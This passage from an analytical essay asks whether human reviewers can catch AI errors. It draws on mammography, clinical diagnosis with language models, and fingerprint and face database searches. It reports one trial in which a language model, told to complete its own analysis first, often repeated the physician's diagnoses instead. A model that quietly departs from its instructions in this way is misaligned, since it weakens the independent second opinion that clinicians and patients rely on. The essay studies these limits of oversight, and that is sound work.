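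The estimate is rough, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the aid also did somewhat worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the aid had not misled anyone, so it may have been the weaker group, although its higher share of radiologists (twelve of twenty readers, against six of nineteen) suggests the opposite. Experienced readers who later reviewed the cancers thought six were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the group with the aid still did worse on cancers with no marks at all, at 33% against 54%.

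The aid's makers designed it to draw attention to suspicious spots and told users not to treat an unmarked area as safe. But it also marked most healthy images, so readers could learn more from an image with no marks than from one with several. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took an unmarked image as reassurance. The aid now missed two thirds of the cancers, up from about a third in the earlier trial, and some readers did not notice the increase. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful.

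The group then reanalysed the British trial's 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013). They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and a reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. The aid had no effect on average, but it helped some readers and hindered others. With it, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

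The harm to the best readers is the more striking result but the less reliable one. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects lay, and the result depends on six people and fifteen cancers. They also identified the best readers by their unaided scores, so some of those readers had probably been lucky, and their luck would not carry over to a second reading. The team thought this was unlikely to matter because skill and the share of cancers found were only weakly related.

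The same data give firmer evidence that readers and the aid have difficulty with the same kinds of cancer. Unaided, the less skilled readers found 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the difficult ones. The aid on its own marked 82% and 27%, so it could offer the least help with the cancers that readers missed most often. (Another table in the paper lists four more cancers as marked by the aid, which would narrow the gap between its two rates but not close it.)

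### Cancers that two radiologists had missed

That detection aid dates from around 2000, and today's systems learn from hundreds of thousands of images. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked whether two newer models, GMIC and GLAM, struggle with the cancers that radiologists miss. They studied 729 women whose cancer the Australian screening programme had detected after two radiologists had independently passed an earlier mammogram as normal. Experts who reviewed the earlier images judged that, in about a quarter of the women, the cancer had been visible and the radiologists should have acted on it.

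GMIC detected 83% of these "missed" cancers and 90% of the rest. GLAM detected 80% and 87%. Both models therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on cancers that two radiologists had once missed. They also did worse on cancers whose position two radiologists marked differently. Jiang and colleagues conclude that GMIC, if added to a pair of radiologists, might catch over 82% of the cancers they would overlook.

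That conclusion does not follow, because the models were almost certainly tested on the wrong images. The paper doesn't state outright whether they were given the earlier mammograms or the later ones, from the round in which the programme found the cancer. But GMIC detected about 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier images even in hindsight, which makes sense only if it was given the later ones. By then the tumours had had time to grow, and human readers had found all of them. The set also contained no known interval cancers. So the study shows that a cancer that was hard for people to detect in one round tends to be somewhat harder for AI in the next, but it cannot show how often both miss the same cancer on the same image.

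In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study by Google and the British National Health Service, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on the original mammograms of 115,973 women. They used 39 months of records to find out who had developed cancer.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | AI flagged the original mammogram | AI missed (approximate number) |
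|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 91% | 76 |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25% | 252 |
| At the next screening, three years later | 789 | 25% | 591 |

The human readers missed 1,125 of these 2,001 cancers, and the AI missed about 919. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same cancer in about 517 cases, but this happened in about 843. The human readers therefore missed 92% of the cancers that the AI missed.

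Much of that overlap, however, reflects the limits of the mammogram. Some of the tumours were too small to see at the time, and some may not have existed yet. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, in 69% of them, found nothing abnormal even in hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), which used a layered form of X-ray, radiologists found nothing abnormal for 41% of 46 interval cancers and called only 17% clear misses. Anyone trying to improve the check needs to know why it failed, because training and extra readers help only with cancers that somebody could have seen.

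Kelly's figures also count against the strong form of the argument, in which people and AI are blind to the same things. The AI flagged about 280 women whose cancers two human readers had missed. Some of these were luck, since the AI flagged 6.5% of all women and marked the exact lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. Human screening also caught 76 cancers that the AI missed. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, the new pair found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but lost 40 that they had caught. That is a good result overall, but the simulation doesn't show whether real radiologists would have acted on the AI's warnings.

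### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist can benefit from a partner with partly different blind spots only by knowing how much of the partner's opinion is new. Researchers at MIT and Harvard tested this with more than 225 radiologists and an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million chest X-rays. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, described the results to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The tool alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it, but access to it did not make them more accurate on average.

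The average again combined gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the tool made a confident prediction, especially that a patient was healthy. When its prediction was uncertain, they did worse than without the tool. Moehring puts this down to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight overall and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray.

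To illustrate the second mistake, suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate from 10% to 50%. The odds have risen ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. The AI's estimate is also 50%, based entirely on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and arrive at 90%.

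This adds a further problem to shared blind spots, because a person who misreads a shadow in the same way as the machine may come away more confident than either had reason to be. These radiologists on the whole gave the AI too little weight, which complicates the usual worry that people defer to it too much. Telling them to trust it less would have made that mistake worse, and telling them to trust it more would not have corrected the overconfidence that comes from shared errors.

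Moehring suggests training AI tools to pick up what radiologists are not already using, even if that makes the tools less accurate on their own. Strigini and colleagues reached much the same idea from their model in 2003.

### Screening trials and the cancers that still get through

Trials in working clinics are a better guide to what radiologists and AI miss together than laboratory readings, where half the images may show cancer and nobody's health depends on the answer. The largest trial with results so far is Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI-supported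 method cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. News reports described this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the interval cancer rate with AI support was not more than 20% worse, the margin its designers had set in advance.

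Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all the cancers found at or between screenings, against 73.8% without it. The improvement may be smaller than it sounds. Together with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, but it did little to reduce the number of cancers that everyone misses and that are diagnosed soon afterward. However, the AI group did at least about as well with far fewer second readings by people, which suggests that a second radiologist mostly repeats the first.

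*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a German study that kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. Of the 15,356 women in the study, 115 turned out to have cancer. The two radiologists found 105 of these cancers. The AI found 102, including ten that the radiologists missed, but it missed thirteen that they found.

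The AI and the radiologists also missed different kinds of cancer. Nine of the ten extra cancers the AI found were invasive but slow-growing, while four of the thirteen it missed were "triple-negative", an aggressive type. Here, at least, people could see some of the AI's most dangerous errors. Kelly and colleagues found no such difference, as about nine in ten of the extra cancers found by either approach were high-risk.

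Triple reading found all 115 cancers in the German figures, but the study counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had found, so it cannot show how many all three missed. The radiologists missed about 10% of the cancers that the AI found. If their misses were independent of the AI's, they also missed about 10% of those that the AI did not find, and only one or two cancers escaped all three readers. But according to Lehnen and colleagues, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. If that rate held here, the 105 cancers that the radiologists found imply about 150 in total, and all three readers missed about 35 of them.

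Radiologists also made the final decision on the AI's warnings. Adding its alarms raised the number of cases sent to a panel of radiologists from 1,403 to 2,264, but the number of women recalled rose only from 689 to 838. The panel dismissed the other 700 or so additional cases, and any cancers among them would not appear in the results. A chest X-ray study had a similar limitation. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used software to compare 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' signed reports, and it flagged 5,289 possible omissions. A radiologist working for the vendor reviewed these at about three seconds each and kept 47, of which the hospitals confirmed 35. If the software had detected a real abnormality that the reviewer could not recognise, the study would have counted it as a false alarm.

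Larger trials should narrow the uncertainty about interval cancers. In November 2026, England launched one that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Another Swedish trial used MRI to look for cancers that do not show on a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes how researchers used AI to select 1,315 women with normal-looking mammograms but high risk scores, then offered MRI scans to a randomly chosen part of the group. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. There were 26.1 such cases per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The AI had to identify the women whose normal mammograms were least trustworthy, but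 it did not have to find the tumours, because MRI could give radiologists evidence that the mammograms did not contain.

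## Physicians and language models diagnosing the same patients

Whether a mammogram shows cancer is a yes-or-no question, so two readers who both overlook a tumour have made the same mistake. Diagnosing a patient from a written case history is more open-ended, so two doctors can both be wrong and still disagree. A doctor and a language model might disagree even more often, because they learned medicine in different ways. Diagnosis from case histories therefore provides the best evidence for the reply that diverse reviewers can repair human review.

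### Groups whose members never met

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals and trainees practise on cases that other users submit. Each case gives details such as a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had already submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Zöller and colleagues gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was the one that the case's author supplied and the platform's medical editors approved.

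The groups existed only in software. Zöller and colleagues assembled them afterwards from answers that people and models had given separately:

1. They matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical catalogue, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" would count as the same answer.
2. Each diagnosis earned 1/r points, where r is its place on the list. First place earned one point, second place half a point, and so on.
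3. They multiplied the points by a weight that reflected how well the source had done on a fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one, because many had solved only a few cases.
4. They added up the points across the group and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

They then tested the groups on the other four fifths of the cases.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a patient has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. One doctor ranks asthma first, another ranks tuberculosis first, and a language model ranks lymphoma first, but all three rank sarcoidosis second. If all three carry equal weight, and a first choice earns one point and a second choice half a point, each wrong diagnosis scores one and sarcoidosis scores one and a half, so the group gets the right answer even though none of its members put it first.

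In Zöller's data, mixed groups of physicians and models did better than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician improved the results of every model. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician. Combining models can also help. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models listed the right diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, and groups of three did so in 75.3%. But in Zöller's data, adding physicians improved even the group of all five models.

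The possible gain was moderate. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% of those. Pairing the two could therefore raise the success rate from 66% to at most 76%, and only if the merged top five never dropped a right answer. For the weakest model, pairing could raise the rate from 46% to at most about 67%. Physicians could add least to the best model, which suggests that they will add less as models improve. All five models are now more than two years old. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the straightforward ones common in everyday practice.

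### Different errors, but often on the same patients

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to people and models making different kinds of errors. Two models agreed on their top diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Mark Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson that a vote goes wrong only when most of its members make the same error. His objection partly applies here, because with more than 83,000 disorders in the catalogue, wrong diagnoses can easily differ from each other while correct ones match.

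But two parties can give different wrong answers and still fail on the same patients. Zöller's percentages also show how often that happened, with a "miss" meaning that the right diagnosis was nowhere on the list:

| Physicians and model | Model misses | Physicians miss, all cases | Physicians miss, cases the model missed | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician, best model | 34% | 49% | 70% | 24% | 17% |
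| One physician, weakest model | 54% | 49% | 62% | 33% | 26% |
| Five physicians, best model | 34% | 22% | 45% | 15% | 7% |
| Five physicians, weakest model | 54% | 22% | 35% | 19% | 12% |

The covariance of failure is positive in every row, meaning that physicians and models missed the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. A single physician missed about half of all cases but 70% of those that the best model missed. Pooling five physicians cut their misses by more than half, but the remaining misses overlapped more with the best model's. The ratio of joint failures to the number expected from independent errors rose from 1.4 to about 2.

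Some of this overlap may come from the scoring. If a case's author used an unusual term, the software could mark correct answers from both physicians and models as wrong. Physicians could also stop after one diagnosis, while the models had to give five, which makes the physicians look weaker overall.

A physician reviewing the model's answer might catch more errors than the table suggests. A physician who suspects tuberculosis has a reason to question a diagnosis of lymphoma, even if the patient has neither. The disagreement can prompt another test or a call to a specialist, but only if the physician still suspects tuberculosis after reading the model's answer.

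### What contact does to independent judgement

Suppose the model in the sarcoidosis example sees the first doctor's list before answering and repeats it. The vote then counts that doctor's opinion twice, so asthma gets two points, sarcoidosis still gets one and a half, and the group reaches the wrong diagnosis.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such copying. The trial randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaborative diagnosis. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others diagnosed each case alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and asked for a second opinion. According to the 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's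 input.

The person running the sessions noticed that the model did not always do so. The team therefore sampled 58 cases, 29 from each arm, and compared the model's answers with physicians' unaided diagnoses. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

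The team did not plan this small analysis in advance, and it covers one model that is now old. The overlap also does not show that the model repeated mistakes, since many of the physicians' diagnoses were presumably reasonable. The model listed five diagnoses, so even after repeating three it had room for two of its own. Still, a hospital that asked this model for a second opinion would often have received one that partly repeated its own physician's. Software can prevent this by sending the model the case without the physician's answers, which is more reliable than instructing the model to ignore them.

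AI still helped the physicians, who scored 75% without it, 82% after the model's second opinion and 85% when they saw its analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. But neither way of working did better than the model alone, which averaged 87%. The trial therefore does not show complementarity, in which physician and model together are more accurate than either alone.

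Physicians also move towards the model's answers, and no software setting can stop that once they have read them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

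The physicians given flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning and 18 points lower on their top diagnosis across all six cases, after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

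But deference explains only part of this loss, because Qazi and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis alone, but would have got it right with correct advice from ChatGPT, adds to the measured loss without having given up a correct answer. The researchers also chose the errors themselves. A model's own errors may fall on harder cases, where physicians are less likely to notice them.

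### Judging first

The usual proposal for reducing deference to AI is cognitive forcing, which here means making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested it under harsh conditions. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers cut from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

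The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means they failed to catch about 42% of its errors. Those who had judged first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). With so few participants, this gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

One possible reason is that committing to a judgement helps only if the judgement is right. The researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the last block, which may have made the cases hard even for an unaided physician. Because no group worked alone on the same material, it is impossible to tell how many of the errors came from deference and how many from difficulty. Neely lists other limits: the study used a laboratory task that tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and AI systems in use seldom fail so abruptly.

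Amoei and colleagues still want clinicians to judge first in every case, although they cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The evidence here that judging first improves the final decision is poor, but recording that first judgement is still necessary to distinguish deference from a shared blind spot.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also offers a theoretical reason why good advice can make decisions worse. It models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence even when both rely on the same facts, as Moehring's radiologists did. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. If it is moderate, the advice does more harm than good unless the AI is strong enough. If it is large, it is always better for one of them to decide alone, the person while the AI is weak and the AI once it is strong.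 In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions on average, but that average is little evidence of who could catch the errors it still makes.

The groups in the study by Zöller and colleagues avoided all these problems because a formula combined the answers and nobody changed their mind. Human review cannot work quite like that, because the reviewer has to read the output. A hospital could collect separate diagnoses from a physician and a model and let a formula choose, but then no person would make the final check. If a physician chooses after seeing both diagnoses, the physician could again defer to the model.

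Zöller and colleagues mention a compromise in which another physician gives an opinion only if the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure. Amoei and colleagues would likewise send disagreements to an independent second clinician. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, and it can catch mistakes that the physician and the model don't share. But when a confident physician and the model make the same mistake, nobody else reviews the case, and the wrong diagnosis takes effect.

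### Auditing joint errors

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often clinicians and a language model fail together before it starts using the model. Clinicians diagnose a sample of the hospital's own cases without help. The exact version of the model that the hospital plans to use gets the same information, and evaluators score both against reference answers. The full results of their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases are:

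| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model might help clinicians correct their mistakes in the 80 cases, but it might mislead them in the 60. Both are wrong in the 15 cases, 2.1 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. These figures describe clinicians and the model working separately, so the hospital would then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

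This model fails the proposed limit of 1.2 times the independent rate, but so would every pairing in the table from Zöller's data, even though combining physicians with models improved their diagnoses. The ratio can also rank pairs in the wrong order for human review. In the hypothetical audit, clinicians are wrong on only 15 of the model's 75 errors, or 20%. In Zöller's data, a single physician missed 70% of the cases that the best model missed, yet the ratio was only 1.4. When physicians miss 49% of all cases, the ratio cannot exceed about 2, even if they miss every case the model misses. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians can catch the model's errors should look first at the share of those cases they would diagnose correctly themselves, which is 80% in the hypothetical audit and 30% in Zöller's data.

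Applying the limit takes many cases. If errors were independent, 1,000 cases would contain about seven joint failures, while the limit is between eight and nine. Chance alone easily moves the count by two or three, so even a pair with independent errors would almost always fail an audit of this size. An audit of 20,000 cases can usually tell the two apart, because the expected number is about 143 and the limit is 171. If an expert needs five minutes to settle each case, the larger audit takes almost 1,700 hours. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for cases that could end in serious harm. If those make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases contains only about ten of them.

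A new version of the model can make the results obsolete. Suppose an update cuts the model's error rate from 7.5% to 5%, but raises joint failures from 1.5% to 2.5% because the remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians find hard. The model is more accurate, but more of its errors would get past a clinician who judges independently. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and would require a new audit after every material change. They concede that auditing will be hardest where vendors update their models often.

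The need for reference answers is harder to get around with money or effort. Without them, a hospital can see only whether the clinician and the model agree. For a yes-or-no question:

**disagreement rate = clinician error rate + model error rate − (2 × joint failure rate)**

With the rates from the hypothetical audit, the two would disagree on 14% of cases (9.5 + 7.5 − 3). They would also disagree on 14% if each erred on 7% of cases and they never erred together, or if each erred on 17% and they erred together on 10%. Asking an expert to settle the disagreements does not help, because on a yes-or-no question the two agree whenever both are wrong.

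An expert panel could supply the reference answers for every case, but it may share the blind spot. If the clinician, the model and the panel all make the same mistake, the audit will count it as a correct answer, so the model will look safer the more widely the profession shares an error.

Diagnoses can often be checked against evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the original case, such as a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the disease. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer, and the graders judged the rest themselves. A hospital that audits the cases whose answers eventually emerge, and extrapolates to the others, could underestimate how often physicians and models are wrong together. Cases that never get a firm answer are probably harder on average, and joint failures tend to concentrate on hard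 cases.

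## Fingerprint and face searches that give reviewers misleading matches

When software searches a fingerprint or face database, the wrong answers it shows a reviewer are the ones that look most like the right answer. This is selection against the reviewer, and it requires neither bad intent nor advanced AI. By contrast, when a physician and a language model misdiagnose the same patient, it is often because the case is hard, and nobody chose the patient to mislead them.

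A fingerprint left at a crime scene, which examiners call a latent print, is often smudged or incomplete. A computer compares it with the prints in a database and lists the most similar ones, and an examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. The culprit's prints will probably be on the list if they are in the database. If they are not, the search still returns a list of similar prints, all from other people.

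### Why larger databases produce closer false matches

As an invented example, suppose one stranger in ten shares at least one distinctive feature with a latent print, one in 100 shares at least two, one in 1,000 at least three, and so on. Among 1,000 strangers, the closest match will typically share about three features with the print. Among a million it will share about six, and among a billion about nine.

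Now suppose that an examiner declares a match whenever eight features agree. Only one stranger in 100 million would fool this examiner, so a test on randomly chosen prints would show almost perfect accuracy. For a whole database:

**expected number of misleading strangers = number of strangers × probability that a random stranger fools the examiner**

On average, a database of a million strangers contains 0.01 people whom the examiner would wrongly accept as a match, and a database of a billion contains ten. If the culprit is missing from the larger database, the search will put those ten people at the top of its list. The examiner is as skilled as before, but will now accept whichever of them comes first.

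A resemblance between prints is also weaker evidence when a search produced the suspect. A search of a billion prints is likely to find an innocent person's print that resembles the one from the crime scene, whereas such a resemblance would be a remarkable coincidence if detectives already suspected that person for other reasons.

Examiners call two similar prints from different people a close non-match. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that close non-matches become more likely as databases grow. The similarity grows slowly, though. In the invented example, the database must hold ten times as many people for each additional shared feature.

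### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it abroad for help. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what the FBI did with the print.

The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His prints were on file because he had been arrested for burglary as a teenager, although the charge had been dismissed. An FBI examiner concluded that the print from Madrid was Mayfield's. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock, secretly searched his home and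 office, and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court wants to secure.

Mayfield's lawyers then chose an outside expert from names the FBI laboratory had recommended, and the court appointed him. On 19 May he testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints they held because of an immigration offence. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in detention.

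Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database. The search had found the closest print that was, which, as the Inspector General observed, is what its designers intended. Ten of the features that the FBI had used to identify Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. The court's expert said afterwards that he had never seen or read of two different people's prints sharing even eight features.

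The Inspector General found that the resemblance alone did not explain the mistake. After finding about ten genuine similarities, the examiners began to reason backwards, using Mayfield's clear print to interpret blurred parts of the latent one. Five of the features they marked had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. They also relied on apparent pores and other tiny details that the latent print was probably too unclear to show. At many of the points they counted, they could not tell whether a ridge ended or split in two.

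The examiners also had explanations for the differences. Under FBI rules, even one difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match. The whole upper left part of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's. The examiners decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, even though the ridges and the pressure suggested a single touch. Each explanation was plausible on its own, but the Inspector General thought there were too many of them.

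Not all fingerprint experts shared this blind spot. On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. They noticed the same mismatch in the upper left and did not explain it away. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out what the Spanish objection was. It then sent the unit chief to Madrid to explain its reasoning. According to the sworn statement given to the judge in support of Mayfield's arrest, the Spanish police were believed to have "felt satisfied" with the FBI's identification. Spanish officials who attended the Madrid meeting denied that anyone on their side had agreed with the identification.

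Mayfield was freed because the Spanish police found a better match, not because they had disputed the FBI's identification. They found that match because documents with Daoud's name turned up in an apartment where suspects had blown themselves up. Without that evidence, the dispute would have remained one laboratory's opinion against another's. Even with Daoud's prints to compare, FBI examiners initially declared the latent print useless for identification, and they did not conclude that it was his until June.

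Mayfield's case had unusual consequences, but its cause may not have been unusual. A fingerprint examiner who served 14 years on the board that investigated complaints about certified examiners told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time. He said all but one had begun with a computer search. This is one person's recollection, and it does not show what share of searches lead to wrong identifications.

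### How often examiners accept a false match

The highest error rates come from a mandatory proficiency test that deliberately included two pairs of closely similar but non-matching fingerprints. Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu, whose abstract appears in Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), analysed results from the 125 fingerprint agencies that completed the test. They found that 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) wrongly declared a match on one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) did so on the other.

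Tests on a wider range of prints give much lower rates. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The pool included 224 pairs from different fingers, drawn from difficult comparisons that FBI searches had produced. Examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of these pairs, a rate of about 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same error.

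The most recent large study found almost the same result. For *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues tested 156 examiners on prints retrieved by the FBI's current search system. Each examiner received 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same person. Examiners were not told these proportions, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). They declared false matches in 0.2% of their responses to pairs from different people. One examiner made most of these errors, and again no two examiners made the same one.

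That is strong evidence against a large shared blind spot for false matches. About 75 examiners saw each of the 151 pairs from different people. If any pair had been as misleading as the harder one in Koehler and Liu's test, about 20 of its examiners would have got it wrong. But pairs like that could still make up as much as 2% of search results without appearing in a sample of 151, and Koehler and Liu's two pairs show that they exist. An average error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% is therefore reassuring about a typical search, but it is little evidence of how examiners would judge a rare misleading pair like the one in the Mayfield case.

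The FBI's database also more than doubled between the two studies, from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the draft instructions for the later study. The researchers worried this would cause more false matches, but Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. This is less surprising than it sounds, because in the invented example, such an increase would give the closest stranger only about a third of a feature more in common with the print, a difference that a study with so few false matches would be unlikely to detect.

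Examiners far more often shared the opposite mistake, rejecting a true match. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, they did this in 7.5% of comparisons. Some 85% of them did it at least once, although 65% said they knew of no such error in their careers. Some pairs, often with distorted prints, misled examiners much more than others, so two examiners would both reject a true match more often than if their errors were independent. Hicklin and colleagues found that a different examiner reproduced 15% of these errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that when Ulery's team retested some of its examiners about seven months later, the examiners repeated none of their false matches but 30% of their wrong rejections. Examiners' shared errors therefore protect some guilty people more often than they endanger innocent ones.

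An important limit of these studies is that the examiners knew they were being tested, and many were volunteers. Real casework can add checks that the tests left out, but it can also add the influences that misled the FBI in 2004, such as a colleague's opinion and, later, a suspect who seemed to fit.

### Passport staff checking face searches

People are worse at matching unfamiliar faces than trained examiners are at matching fingerprints, even when no search has made the face-matching task harder. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photos on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else.

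White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a fraud check that Australian passport staff do with the help of software. The software compares an applicant's photo with existing passport photos and returns the eight most similar. Staff then look for the same person under a different name. In the experiment, half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

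| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review search results | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists but caught no fraud. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day at work and still did no better than untrained people, and years of service made no difference. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, which suggests that an employer could gain more by testing applicants than by waiting for them to become experienced.

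White and colleagues conclude that searching millions of photos makes the human's job significantly harder. In an older experiment, where researchers rather than software assembled the line-ups, participants made errors on only 30% of trials, even with ten faces to choose from. Many of the photos in the newer study were up to ten years apart, which makes the right person harder to recognise, but age differences cannot explain why people so often picked a stranger from lists that did not include the applicant.

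An unplanned comparison in their data supports this. Participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52.3%) than on white applicants (48.1%), the opposite of what earlier studies would suggest. White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software many more white faces to search for lookalikes.

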